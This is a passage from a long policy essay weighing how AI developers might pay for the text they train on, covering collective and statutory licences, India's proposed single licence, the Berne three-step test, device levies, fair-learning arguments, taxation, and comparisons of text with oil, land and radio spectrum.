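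| Statutory licence | The legislature | 11 trillion | $720 | $1.20 if she claims it |

The last three rows use the same fee to show how the shares shrink, but a developer would pay more for a licence that covered more text. A statutory fee of 5 per cent on revenue of $20 billion would raise $1 billion, and the blogger would get $24. A collecting society could also give books more weight than web pages. Even so, the voluntary licence would have to cost about $6 billion to match HarperCollins's price per word, so a publisher that can negotiate its own deal will usually prefer to do so.

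### Whether licences can cover enough text

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, thinks the collective licensing used for music would not work for AI training. ASCAP, an American collecting society for songwriters, sells radio stations and restaurants a single licence to play millions of songs, and pays songwriters according to the number of performances. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), Sag imagines a similar "Large Language Model Rights Association". A radio station knows which songs it has played, but when a chatbot answers a question about brake pads, nobody has a reliable way to trace the answer to particular works. Sag compares the association to a tax or the sale of indulgences, and expects that, because it could not tie payment to use, it would pay the large rights holders who already have deals and almost nobody else.

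Sag also thinks that direct deals cannot supply enough text, because the few sellers large enough to be worth negotiating with don't own enough. *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used. Even the imaginary society with 1.1 million books has only 100 billion words, which come to less than 1 per cent of those tokens.

Many of the deals that publishers cite as proof that a market works are for something other than permission to train. Google's deal with Reddit is for reliable access, since Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and could not sue a developer for infringing it. Other deals let a chatbot look up current articles and quote from them, and Sag accepts that there is a plausible case for licensing that use.

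Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, makes a narrower claim, about publishers' works alone. He accuses developers of putting speed to market ahead of copyright and then claiming that they could not have licensed everything they needed. He and Sag could both be right, since a developer could license most professionally published books and still have no practical way to license the rest of the web. But licensing the books would make the model lawful only if the developer were free to use a blogger's posts without permission. Copyright gives bloggers the same rights as novelists, so anyone who wants licences for books alone needs a reason for treating bloggers differently.

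Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, assessed collective licensing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to the summary in *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), she found that large publishers may be able to negotiate, but that transaction costs are prohibitive for individual authors unless somebody intervenes. Her 2025 lecture slides, *Generative AI*, list the obstacles.

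One difficulty is deciding who holds the right to license AI training. Many authors signed their publishing contracts before anyone had thought of it, so authors and publishers can both claim the money. Another is that, outside music, the United States has few collecting societies, and those few probably lack both the rights and the text files that developers want. Rights holders who set a price together might also need an exemption from competition law. If Congress made licences compulsory, Samuelson suspects that established companies would be happy "to have the ladder pulled up behind them", because the largest AI companies could afford the licences and newcomers might not.

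American attempts at collective licensing have a poor record. A court rejected a proposed settlement of the Google Books lawsuit, under which Google would have paid $60 a book and kept 37 per cent of the revenue from selling access to its scans, with the other 63 per cent going to a registry for rights holders. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence with a similar aim, and most responses were negative. Samuelson expects that running a licence for AI training would probably cost more than many people received from it. That seems right for the blogger, since checking her identity and sending her a payment would cost more than $1.20.

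Gervais and Finlay reply that collecting societies exist because negotiation is expensive. When a licence costs more to arrange than it is worth, people either give up on using the work or use it without paying, as Gervais and Finlay think developers have done. One licence from a society could cover millions of books and spare the developer a good deal of legal risk. They think direct deals suit valuable catalogues better and do not want collective licences to replace them. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences, hosts their paper on its website.

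Collecting societies have begun to sell licences for AI, but few do what Gervais and Finlay have in mind. The British society CLA offers one for training on published text. The Copyright Clearance Center's licence lets businesses use works with AI internally, and Australia's Copyright Agency lets business customers put news articles into prompts. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM announced a licence for music. Bloggers have a better prospect in Real Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website state its terms in a form that software can read. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes the organisation behind it, which negotiates with AI companies and collects royalties for websites. The blogger could join, but she would receive money only if developers agreed to pay.

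Anita Huss-Ekerhult and Antonios Baris make the collecting societies' general case in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (2025). However, a 2025 survey of EU governments found that the societies' licences for AI training were still rare, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). The societies can license only the works of people who have heard of them and signed up, and they have little bargaining power with developers who can go straight to the largest publishers.

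### Voluntary licensing in Washington and Brussels

The US Copyright Office took a position close to the societies' in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on AI training. It found that some training would be fair use and some would not. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention, and considering extended collective licences only where the market had failed for a particular kind of work. Samuelson records that the administration dismissed the head of the office the day after the report appeared, and that she has said the report's conclusions were the reason.

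In the European Union, a developer may already copy works from the web for commercial text mining unless the rights holder has opted out in an appropriate form. A blogger can therefore opt out or let developers use her posts, but neither choice earns her any money.

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* on 10 March 2026, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Members asked the European Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector, open to individual creators, and insisted that rights holders must remain free to refuse. They also rejected a global licence in exchange for a flat payment, and asked the Commission to look for a way of paying for past use.

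Two of the Parliament's requests would strengthen the position of small rights holders. Under the first, if a developer did not fully disclose what it had used, courts would presume that it had used the rights holder's work unless it proved otherwise. Vincent proposes a similar presumption, but it leads to a tax rather than a claim for infringement. The second would apply EU copyright law to every model sold in the EU, wherever the developer had trained it.

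The resolution is not binding. The European Commission promised in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) to explore whether new measures were needed to make licensing easier. It was also preparing a review of the EU's 2019 copyright directive and finishing a study of a central register of opt-outs.

### India's single licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade formed a committee in April 2025 and published the committee's proposal in a December 2025 working paper with the slogan "One Nation One License One Payment". According to the IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee rejected both a free exception for text mining, which technology companies wanted, and voluntary licensing, which creators wanted.

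Under its plan, developers would get a mandatory blanket licence to train on any work they had accessed lawfully. They would owe royalties only once they had commercialised their systems, according to a press release that TaxTMI reproduces. They would then pay a percentage of their global revenue, with no minimum threshold, to a single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. A government-appointed committee would set the rate and review it every three years.

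The collective would pass the money to member organisations, one for each class of work. These organisations would pay anyone registered with them, including non-members. The publisher would register its books, and the blogger would register her posts. Neither could refuse the licence, but the publisher could still charge for access by keeping its books behind a paywall.

In its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, part of an Indian law school, criticises the licence because it would also cover past training. The requirement of lawful access would apply only to future training, so a developer that had trained on pirated books could make its past use legal by paying the royalty. The centre also expects that millions of registrants would each receive very little, and that more writers would put their work behind paywalls.

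The most damaging objection to an Indian licence is that Indian copyright law applies only in India. A developer that copied and processed its training text on servers elsewhere would not infringe that law, even if it later sold the model to Indians, so it would not need the licence and would owe nothing. The royalty would then fall mainly on companies that trained their models in India, which the government is trying to encourage.

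The plan has stalled. The CADE Project's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy* reports that the department extended its consultation to 6 February 2026. According to a news report that LexisNexis carries, a senior official, Himani Pande, had said a second paper would follow in about two months, and the government would then probably propose an amendment to the Copyright Act. By early October the committee had gone quiet and still not prepared the second paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

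The Delhi High Court has also differed from the working paper. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. This is a stronger objection to separate deals than to a single licence, which is meant to avoid this difficulty.

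### The three-step test

A statutory licence takes away an author's right to refuse, and international law limits when a government may do that. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, allows exceptions to the right of reproduction only in certain special cases, and only if they do not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Lawyers call this the three-step test, and the World Trade Organization applies a similar one. Separate clauses in the convention allow compulsory licences for broadcasting and recorded music, but none does so for training on text.

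WTO rules allow exceptions to copyright only in "certain special cases". In 2000, a WTO panel ruled against an American law that let many restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The law covered most restaurants and nearly half of shops, which the panel considered too many for a special case. A licence for nearly everything ever written seems even harder to count as one. But exceptions for private copying also affect enormous numbers of works, and they are allowed because the law defines their purpose precisely. A licence limited to AI training might be allowed for the same reason.

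The usual defence on normal exploitation is that training on any one work earns its owner very little, so a licence would not interfere with a significant source of income. That is convincing for a blogger but less so for an author who could get $2,500 from a deal like HarperCollins's, and it will weaken further if such deals become common. A licence that also covered the model's output would be harder to defend, because that output may compete with the author's books.

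**Unreasonable prejudice.** According to Wolters Kluwer, Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, argues that fair payment can make even a broad exception acceptable if authors can still opt out. India's licence would pay authors but not let them opt out.

A licence for copying alone has the best chance of passing the test, but it would leave the developer open to lawsuits over the model's output, because a model can sometimes reproduce passages it learned in training. A licence wide enough to protect the developer from those lawsuits would probably fail the test.

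Breaking the rule does not always cost a government much. The United States left its law on restaurant music in place and agreed to pay $3.3 million to cover three years. The convention also mainly protects foreign works, so India could impose tougher terms on its own authors. But a licence covering only Indian works would be of little use to developers.

### A levy like the one on blank tapes

Governments have faced the problem of untraceable copying before. When people began recording music at home, nobody could work out who had copied which song, and nobody wanted police searching homes for recordings. In 1965, West Germany let people copy for private use and charged the makers of recording equipment. Many countries now charge manufacturers or importers a levy on blank media and devices with storage, and collecting societies share out the money.

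France's levy raises roughly a quarter of a billion euros a year, or less than €4 per inhabitant. A quarter of the money goes to cultural activities such as festivals and training for artists. Of the remaining money for music, half goes to authors, a quarter to performers and a quarter to producers. Societies divide these shares using estimates of what people copy, because they cannot observe the copying. Sag is therefore right that payment for AI training could not follow use as ASCAP's payments do, but the levy shows that a collecting society can operate without that link, although it cannot pay each author accurately.

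The American version of such a levy missed most of the copying it was meant to compensate, because people moved their music to devices it did not cover. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put a levy of 2 per cent on digital audio recorders and 3 per cent on blank digital media. For every $100 collected, record companies get $38.40, featured performers $25.60 and session musicians and singers $2.67, while songwriters and music publishers get $16.67 each. But the computer industry persuaded Congress to leave out hard drives, as Samuelson notes. People soon moved their music to computers and MP3 players, and a court held that the law did not cover a popular early player.

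Senftleben has proposed a levy on generative AI systems that can produce literary and artistic work. He argues against charging developers for training, because they would have to pay before they had anything to sell, which could hold back innovation. Charging for commercial use would also avoid India's problem with geography, since a company that moved its servers out of a country would still owe the levy when it sold there. *A literature review of “lawful” text and data mining* includes a related proposal from Tylec and colleagues, modelled on the private-copying levy.

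Senftleben's main reason for the levy is that machine-made text, music and pictures will take work away from human authors. A company that had licensed every word of its training data would still have to pay, as it would under Bearer-Friend and Polcz's equity tax. Collecting societies would put the money into social and cultural funds for authors instead of calculating what each work had earned. The publisher could not count on a payment for its 2,000 books, and the blogger could apply for a grant if the societies accepted her as an author.

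## The view that nothing is owed for past public writing

AI developers, many copyright scholars, digital-rights campaigners and some authors hold this view. They generally accept that a chatbot should not reproduce whole chapters of a novel, but they deny that training on openly available text creates a debt to its writers or to the public. They add that paying now could not prompt anyone to write text that already exists.

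### Learning from a text

Lemley and Casey (2021) made the main legal argument for this view in *Fair Learning*, before chatbots became common. Copyright protects expression, meaning an author's particular words and their arrangement, but not facts or ideas, which anyone may use. It restricts acts such as copying, distributing and performing a work, but not reading it. A mechanic can therefore read everything the bicycle blogger has written and use what they learn to open a repair shop next door to her.

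A computer cannot read a blog without copying it, and the law restricts copying. Lemley and Casey regard this as an accident of how machines work. A developer of self-driving cars copies photographs to teach the car what a stop sign looks like, and does not care how the photographer lit the scene. Lemley and Casey want courts to presume that copying is fair when its only purpose is to get at the parts of a work that copyright leaves free. Courts had already excused some copying for similar reasons. One let the game publisher Accolade copy Sega's software, because Accolade could not otherwise find out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Others let Google scan books in bulk to make them searchable.

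Lemley and Casey would be less generous to a system that learns from an author's expression in order to produce more of it, such as a model trained to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande, because its songs might compete with hers. In 2021 they could treat such systems as exceptions, but a current chatbot learns how to adjust a bicycle's gears from blogs and how to pace a chapter from novels, and its developer sells both abilities to the same customers. Their test favours the developer over the blogger but leaves the novelist's case open.

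Competition worries novelists most. The Authors Guild thinks unlicensed AI does writers far more serious harm than any earlier technology, partly because a model trained on their work can produce text that competes with it. A model can produce twenty novels in an afternoon, as many as someone who learned to write by reading novels might publish in a lifetime.

*Unfair Learning* (2025) argues that the comparison with human readers weakens the developers' case. People remember less of what they read than a model does, so they are less likely to copy it, and they write far more slowly, so they compete less. If a company may copy millions of books because it wants only the ideas in them, a student should also be allowed to download a textbook without paying because he wants only the facts, and hardly anyone would need to pay for books.

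Lemley and Casey's test can distinguish the student from an AI developer. Publishers sell textbooks to students, so a free copy replaces a sale, but nobody writes a textbook hoping to sell it to an AI developer. Deals like HarperCollins's weaken this distinction every year, because developers are now customers too. Lemley and Casey reply that a market for licences cannot prove that developers need them, because such a market exists only if training without a licence is unlawful, which is the point in dispute.

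Supporters of the comparison between AI training and human reading seldom mention that human readers, or their libraries, normally buy the book. Buying one copy of each of 1.1 million books at $20 would cost a developer $22 million, whereas licensing them at HarperCollins's rate would cost $5.5 billion. A developer that trained on pirated copies paid neither amount, so it cannot defend itself by saying that it behaved like a reader.

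Some opponents of licensing would compensate authors differently. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, told a UK government consultation that if the law lets developers train freely, it should give authors stronger rights against output that closely resembles their work, perhaps including a share of the revenue. That might help a novelist whose plots and phrases turn up in a chatbot's stories, but it wouldn't help the blogger, because a chatbot can explain how to fix a brake without resembling anything she wrote.

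Supporters of a public share can accept most of Lemley and Casey's argument. Governments often charge for lawful activities. Alaska, for example, taxes oil that companies legally extract from private land. If training is lawful, supporters can no longer object that developers took something without permission, but they can still argue that the public supplied an input and should share in the proceeds.

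### Repayment through cheap tools

Another defence is that the public, though it supplied the input, has already had a good return. Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Collis and Brynjolfsson, in *AI’s overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. The main providers' US revenue was about $7 billion, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

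*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of AI tools from what people would need to be paid to give them up, because the price of a free product does not show what it is worth. In March 2026, the survey offered each of 1,908 American users one sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to go without any AI tools for a month. From the share of people who refused each sum, the researchers calculated an average value of $124.50 a month. That is $172 billion a year across 115 million users, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

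Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, but the total rose because more people were using AI. The total is about $540 for each person in the population, well above the "couple hundred dollars" that Raghavan and Schneier hoped their dividend would pay. A fee that made the tools much more expensive could therefore reduce their value to the public by more than it raised.

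Users' valuations varied widely around the average. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less, while 12 per cent refused even $500. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median was 52 cents. The offers were also hypothetical, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But the calculation counts nobody's valuation above $500, which lowers the total. It also leaves out effects on anyone other than the user, such as writers who lose readers to chatbots.

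Even an exact figure for the benefit to users would not show that developers had repaid the people who wrote the text. A refrigerator is worth far more to most households than it costs, but its manufacturer still has to pay for the steel. If the benefit to users cancelled what developers owed for text, it would also cancel their bills for chips and electricity. Developers can answer that nobody would have made the chips without being paid, whereas people wrote the blog posts anyway. That is an argument that payment is unnecessary, not that the writers have already been repaid.

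The benefit is a more serious alternative to a public dividend, because both go to people whether or not they have written anything. But by the study's figures, about 44 per cent of working-age Americans did not use generative AI, and an equal dividend would pay them too. Developers can also withdraw the benefit. They are spending far more than they earn, and when their investors want a return, they may cut back or end the free versions. If they did, a public shareholding would become more valuable.

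### Fencing off knowledge

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, says that nobody should need "a permission slip to read a webpage", whether with their own eyes or with software. It objects more to letting authors refuse than to paying them. If machine learning required a license from authors, historians who search millions of old newspapers and scientists who use software to sift the research literature would need one too. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, a university group that wanted to study 10,000 novels would owe $50 million.

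Like Samuelson, the EFF expects licensing to favour companies that are already large over small ones. Its example is ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to build an AI legal search tool using the case summaries in Westlaw, the established service. Westlaw refused to license them and sued, and the cost of the case forced ROSS out of business. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS's copying was not fair use.

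The Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work to reach as many people as possible, argues that training AI for scholarship is fair use in the United States. But university libraries get electronic journals and books under licence agreements, and publishers use those agreements to take that right away.

New technology may do the same to the open web. "Pay-to-crawl" systems make software identify itself and pay before it can collect a page. *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025) describes how they work. It was published by Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind the standard licences with which authors let anyone reuse their work. Creative Commons accepts that the systems may help websites to survive, but warns that careless use could shut out researchers, teachers and museums. It also fears that a blunt payment barrier could block research, translation and accessibility tools,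 for which legislators and courts have spent years working out exceptions to copyright.

A licensing scheme can exempt research and education, as EU law already does for some non-commercial research. It can also remove copyright owners' power to refuse. Under a statutory licence, Westlaw would have had to accept ROSS's money, though ROSS might still have found the fee too high. A briefing for the European Parliament (2025) found that a statutory licence did best for society among the realistic options, under most of the assumptions it tested. But the Parliament has insisted on the right to refuse that worries the EFF.

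The objection mostly does not apply to the proposals for a public share, because they would charge AI companies without giving any writer the power to stop a researcher.

Taking text without payment can also reduce public access to it. Creative Commons, which spent 25 years encouraging people to share, now says that sharing needs "guardrails". Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) warns that knowledge is moving into private datasets as the commons weakens, and accepts that conditional access is sometimes better than none. A website that loses its visitors to chatbots may close or put everything behind a paywall, and then neither historians nor start-ups could read it.

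The EFF also doubts that writers would see much of the money. It points out that Spotify gave the big record labels a combined 18 per cent of the company, and that artists rarely benefited. Cory Doctorow, an adviser to the EFF, compares giving creators new rights to giving a bullied child more lunch money. That criticism fits a deal like News Corp's, but applies less to a collecting society that pays authors their share directly.

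### Taxing profits in the ordinary way

Every company uses knowledge it did not pay for. Drug makers rely on published biology, and insurers rely on probability theory. Governments tax these companies' profits instead of charging them for each idea, and so collect a share of what the companies earn from the ideas. On this argument, an AI developer that makes a great deal of money from public writing will owe a great deal of tax, and governments need no special theory of data to collect it.

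The argument draws on a principle that economists call neutrality. Under this principle, two companies with the same profit should owe the same tax, whatever they sell, so that tax does not steer investment from one industry to another. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that neutrality was a common theme among experts of differing politics in August 2026, after members of Congress had proposed taxes on data centres and tokens.

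Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, which favours low and simple taxes, expect existing taxes on corporate income, capital gains and property to capture any exceptional returns from AI (*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*). Gordon and Patel instead want heavier taxation of income from capital in general (*AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*). They argue that a special AI tax cannot both slow AI down and raise much money, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to collect. A tax on windfall profits would avoid that problem, but they think windfalls are hard to capture and substantial revenue may be years away.

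Like an oil royalty, a special tax on sales would be flawed because it ignores costs. At 4 per cent, it would take $4 from every $100 of sales, which is 40 per cent of a $10 profit and twice a $2 profit. The Cato Institute (2026) makes this objection to a proposed tax on data centres' revenue, and it applies equally to India's plan for a royalty on developers' global revenue. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) points out another flaw in taxing tokens. Each company decides how its models split text into tokens, so the tax on the same prompt could differ between ChatGPT and Claude.

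Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, come closest to the question of training data. (Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council.) They would rely more on taxes on consumption and economic rents, and they count "unique datasets that cannot be replicated" as a source of rent. They suggest that a corporate income tax could reach such rents if companies could deduct enough to keep a normal return on their investment. Their reasoning applies better to Reddit's archive, which only Reddit can sell, than to a web archive that any developer can download. Such a tax would fall on companies with exclusive control of data, not on everyone who trains on public text.

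Most of these experts were judging taxes meant to help displaced workers or reduce the national debt, and did not examine whether developers owe anything for text. If developers owe something, tax neutrality does not excuse them from paying it. An oil company in Alaska pays tax on its profits, but it still has to pay royalties to the owner of the oil. Ordinary taxation can replace payment for text only if text is like probability theory, which nobody owns, rather than like oil or steel.

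Ordinary taxes also collect less than the argument assumes. *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla made $315 billion of US profits in 2025 and paid 4.9 per cent of it in federal income tax. At the official rate of 21 per cent they would have paid about $66 billion instead of about $15 billion. Some of the difference is only delayed tax, because companies can now deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they buy it and will have less to deduct later. Wamhoff and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Gardner, want Congress to close loopholes in general taxes whatever happens with AI. They also set out the case for going further, which is that AI companies are profiting from knowledge that people shared "under different terms".

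A tax on profits also goes to the country where a company reports them. If that is the United States, a Kenyan or Indian whose writing went into the model gets nothing from the tax. Korinek and Lockwood's consumption taxes and Raghavan and Schneier's fee would instead go to the country where people use the AI.

### Published for anyone to read

Somebody who puts an essay on a public website wants strangers to read it, and cannot choose who reads it or what they do with the ideas. Many people have gone further and released their work under a Creative Commons licence, often on conditions such as giving credit. People often take such a licence as permission to train AI, and Creative Commons says this follows from the licences' design, which grants broad permissions with few conditions. In some countries, the law allows training regardless of the licence.

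An early dispute showed that a use can be legally permitted and still go against what people expect. IBM engineers and the creators of a dataset called MegaFace gathered millions of photographs released under Creative Commons licences, to make face-recognition software work better on people from racial minorities. Lemley and Casey note that the licences allowed this and that the press still condemned it. Press criticism is weak evidence of what the photographers themselves thought, but Creative Commons has since found that its own users disagree. Some are content for AI developers to use their work, some are not, and many are in between.

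Creative Commons has not changed the licences to settle the matter. In September 2026 it reviewed its advice to authors, which it had written with human reuse in mind, and *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* reports that the advice still holds. It had also planned a set of signals to let authors tell developers their wishes. The people it consulted said that signals without enforcement would not shift power, so it is now working on something stronger.

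Most web pages have no open licence, and their authors accepted a narrower range of uses. Suppose the bicycle blogger wrote most of her posts in 2010. She knew that search engines would copy them and accepted this because they sent her readers, but she could not have foreseen a chatbot that learned from her posts and answered her readers' questions itself. A blogger who starts today knows that developers may train on her posts, so the argument from consent is stronger for new writing than for old, although this view is mainly about old writing. Even today, someone who publishes knowing that developers may ignore her wishes has not agreed to the training.

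Defenders can reply that writers' expectations don't matter, because authors have no right to control what readers learn. The mechanic who used the blogger's posts to open a rival shop never had her consent and did not need it. But this reply depends on Lemley and Casey's comparison of training to reading. If the comparison holds, developers never needed permission. If training is a kind of copying that requires permission, the blogger did not give it by posting. So for ordinary web pages, open publication adds little to the argument about learning. It matters more for work under an open licence, whose authors gave up payment in advance, though many of them asked for credit and chatbots rarely give it.

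Paying only those who kept control of their work would give fees to a publisher with a paywall and nothing to the volunteers who write Wikipedia, because they had been generous. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* objects to levies that reach people only through copyright because they would miss those who contributed most to the commons and have the least bargaining power. Since the volunteers gave their work to the public, a public fund could collect the money and use it to support Wikipedia or pay everyone equally, without asking whether each volunteer had agreed to training.

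## Is text like oil?

A barrel of oil burns only once, so an owner who sells it today gives up the chance to sell it later. In economic theory, the price of oil includes a payment for that lost chance.

Suppose every barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $30 to extract, which leaves the owner $50. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, he could sell a barrel now, save the $50 and have $52.50 in a year. He will leave the barrel in the ground only if he expects to clear at least $52.50 on it next year, which means a price of $82.50 if extraction still costs $30. If owners expected less, they would all pump now, and the extra oil would push today's price down until waiting looked equally good. The amount an owner clears therefore has to grow at the rate of interest. After ten years it would be $81.44, and the price would be $111.44. Harold Hotelling published this rule in 1931. Economists call the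 $50 a scarcity rent or, as Livernois notes in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (2009), a royalty.

Suppose a developer pays the bicycle blogger for permission to copy her posts. She can still license them to another developer the next day or in ten years. She hasn't given up any later sale, so her scarcity rent is zero.

AI companies talk about running out of text, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe them as exhausting public data and turning to private sources. Training doesn't use text up, but developers have already trained on what they could find, and training on the same text again teaches the model less each time.

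Using text does not use it up, so the usual reason for a permanent fund does not apply. Alaska saves part of its oil royalties because future Alaskans will have less oil, but they will still have today's text if somebody keeps a copy. The dividend that Raghavan and Schneier propose, which would pay out all the money every few months, therefore suits text better than the Alaskan fund that inspired it. A government might still want to save the money because AI profits may not last, but the same is true in many industries.

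However, depletion explains less about oil than the theory suggests. Livernois reviewed decades of tests and found that new technology, changing estimates of reserves and market structure had all influenced mineral prices more than scarcity rent had. In a study of eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1990, no price clearly rose over the whole period. The rule did better in a study of auctions for the right to cut ancient forest in the American north-west, where winning bids rose at an implied interest rate of 8.6 per cent, though prices varied too much for a strong test. Hart and Spiro (2011) concluded in *The elephant in Hotelling's room* that scarcity rents in oil and coal had historically been marginal or absent.

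In Stickel's Alaskan example, producing either of two barrels leaves one less in the ground, but the low-cost barrel yields $33.14 after costs and the high-cost barrel yields nothing. The $33.14 therefore comes from owning a field where oil is cheap to produce, not from using up the oil. Governments could keep charging for oil even if it never ran out. Likewise, a text survives being used, but that alone doesn't rule out a charge for using it. The charge needs some other source of rent, or a reason unrelated to rent.

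### Whether training consumes text

In Bloomberg Tax's *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* (2024), the column that proposed a tax on parameters, Leahey described the information behind each parameter as not only extracted but, "for lack of a better term, consumed". His hedge suggests that he had doubts about the word "consumed". But his argument depends on it, because he justified Alaska's fund by saying that every barrel extracted leaves one fewer for future generations.

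Less than five months later, Leahey rejected the comparison himself. In Bloomberg Law's *Washington’s Data Broker Tax Is a Promising but Inadequate Move* (2025), he discussed a Washington State bill that would tax companies for collecting residents' personal data, much as severance taxes charge for extracting oil. He argued that the analogy "ultimately falls apart" because companies can store data indefinitely, repackage it and sell it repeatedly. Severance taxes make sense for oil, he wrote, because oil has known uses that consume it.

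He was discussing personal data, but the objection applies at least as well to published writing. A barrel of oil is extracted once and burned once, so a government has an obvious point at which to charge for it. A web page may be copied into a public archive and then used by ten developers, each of which trains five successive models on it. Under a tax on collecting the page, the archive would pay once and the developers would pay nothing. Leahey predicted something similar in Washington, where one company could collect the data, pay the tax and supply everyone else.

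He preferred a tax on keeping data, which would encourage companies to delete what they did not need. That is a sensible aim for people's shopping records, but a tax on keeping published writing would be perverse because it would penalise the archives that preserve it.

### What nonrivalry does to price and ownership

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2019), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which data is nonrival. A company's output in the model is D^η × L, where D is the data it uses, L is its labour and η measures how strongly output depends on data. They guess that η is about 0.06. At that value, a company that doubled its data and kept the same staff would produce about 4 per cent more.

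That is a small gain, but companies can double their data by sharing it, without anyone gathering more. If a hundred companies shared all their data, each would have about a hundred times as much as before and would produce about a third more with the same staff. Oil companies that pooled their barrels would have no more oil per company than before. *Consumers should own their data*, the two economists' summary for general readers, uses a barrel of oil as its example of a good that people cannot share in this way.

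Nonrivalry also makes it hard for data to have a market price. Jones and Tonetti had hoped to include a perfectly competitive data market, with many traders buying and selling at the going rate, but found this impossible because a trader would buy one copy and sell it an unlimited number of times. In practice, competing resellers would push the price down towards the cost of making a copy, which is almost nothing. Text can sell for more only if someone can stop the copying, through copyright, a contract or a paywall. The $5,000 that HarperCollins gets for a book therefore depends both on how useful the book is to developers and on how well the publisher can stop them from copying it without permission.

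Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most licences let the owner sell the text to other developers too, and that exclusive deals cost more. Part of an exclusive fee pays for keeping the text from the buyer's competitors, which benefits the buyer but is a loss to everybody else.

Buyers also have trouble judging text before they pay for it. A refinery can test a sample of crude for density and sulphur while the seller keeps the rest of the cargo, but a developer that receives a text to inspect already has a perfect copy. Farronato (2025), in *Data as the New Oil*, traces this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 observation that buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have it. Oil has published benchmark prices, so Alaska can set its royalty as a percentage of a known value. A 12.5 per cent royalty on the bicycle blog would be a percentage of an unknown value. This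 may change, since oil was also a chaotic local trade before it had common standards, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note, but blog posts differ from one another much more than barrels of the same grade do.

Jones and Tonetti were mainly concerned with who owns the data. In their numerical example, companies that own their customers' data share only 13 per cent of it with other companies, because they fear that a rival would use it to replace them. When customers own the data, they sell 49 per cent of it, close to the ideal of 56 per cent once the model allows for privacy. Customer ownership gives people over 99 per cent of the best possible welfare, company ownership gives them 93 per cent, and a ban on selling data gives them 40 per cent. Jones and Tonetti warn against treating these figures as measurements of the American economy, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous*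 observes that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry.

The result suggests that people should own the data that comes from them and sell it to every developer that wants it, which seems to favour authors. But a novelist may well compete with an AI model that has learned from her novels, unlike a driver who sells the record of her journeys to two car companies. The novelist therefore has the same reason to hold back as the companies in the example. The economic model also assumes that people generate data simply by buying things, so nobody has to pay them to produce it. That is roughly true of product reviews and many forum posts, but not of a novel that took three years to write.

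### Land and radio spectrum

People pay for many things that never run out. A farmer pays rent for a field that will still be there when the lease ends, and phone companies pay governments for the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies, which do not wear out. In 2021, companies bid about $81 billion for one band of frequencies in the United States.

Land and radio frequencies are both rival, though. Two farmers cannot grow different crops on the same square metre, and two phone networks on the same frequency in the same town would interfere with each other. Suppose a frequency is worth $100 million to one company and $80 million to another. In an auction, the first company wins by bidding slightly more than $80 million, which is what the other company loses by going without. The payment measures that loss and ensures that the frequency goes to the company with the better use for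 it.

If the two companies wanted to train on an archive of web pages instead, both could use it and neither would lose anything. A fee of $80 million would only shut out a developer that valued the archive at $60 million, even though its use would have taken nothing from anyone else. A government can still charge for text to raise money, but the fee would not direct the text to whoever values it most, as a spectrum fee does. A charge on profits would avoid shutting out such developers, because a developer's bill would not depend on how much text it copied.

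Land, like text that already exists, has a fixed supply. Economists like taxes on land partly because landowners cannot respond by making less of it. Similarly, a tax on AI cannot change how many posts the blogger wrote in 2010, but she can respond by writing fewer next year.

### Where the profits come from

Even if developers earn more than they need to cover their costs and reward their investors, free text may not explain much of the excess. The following example shows why.

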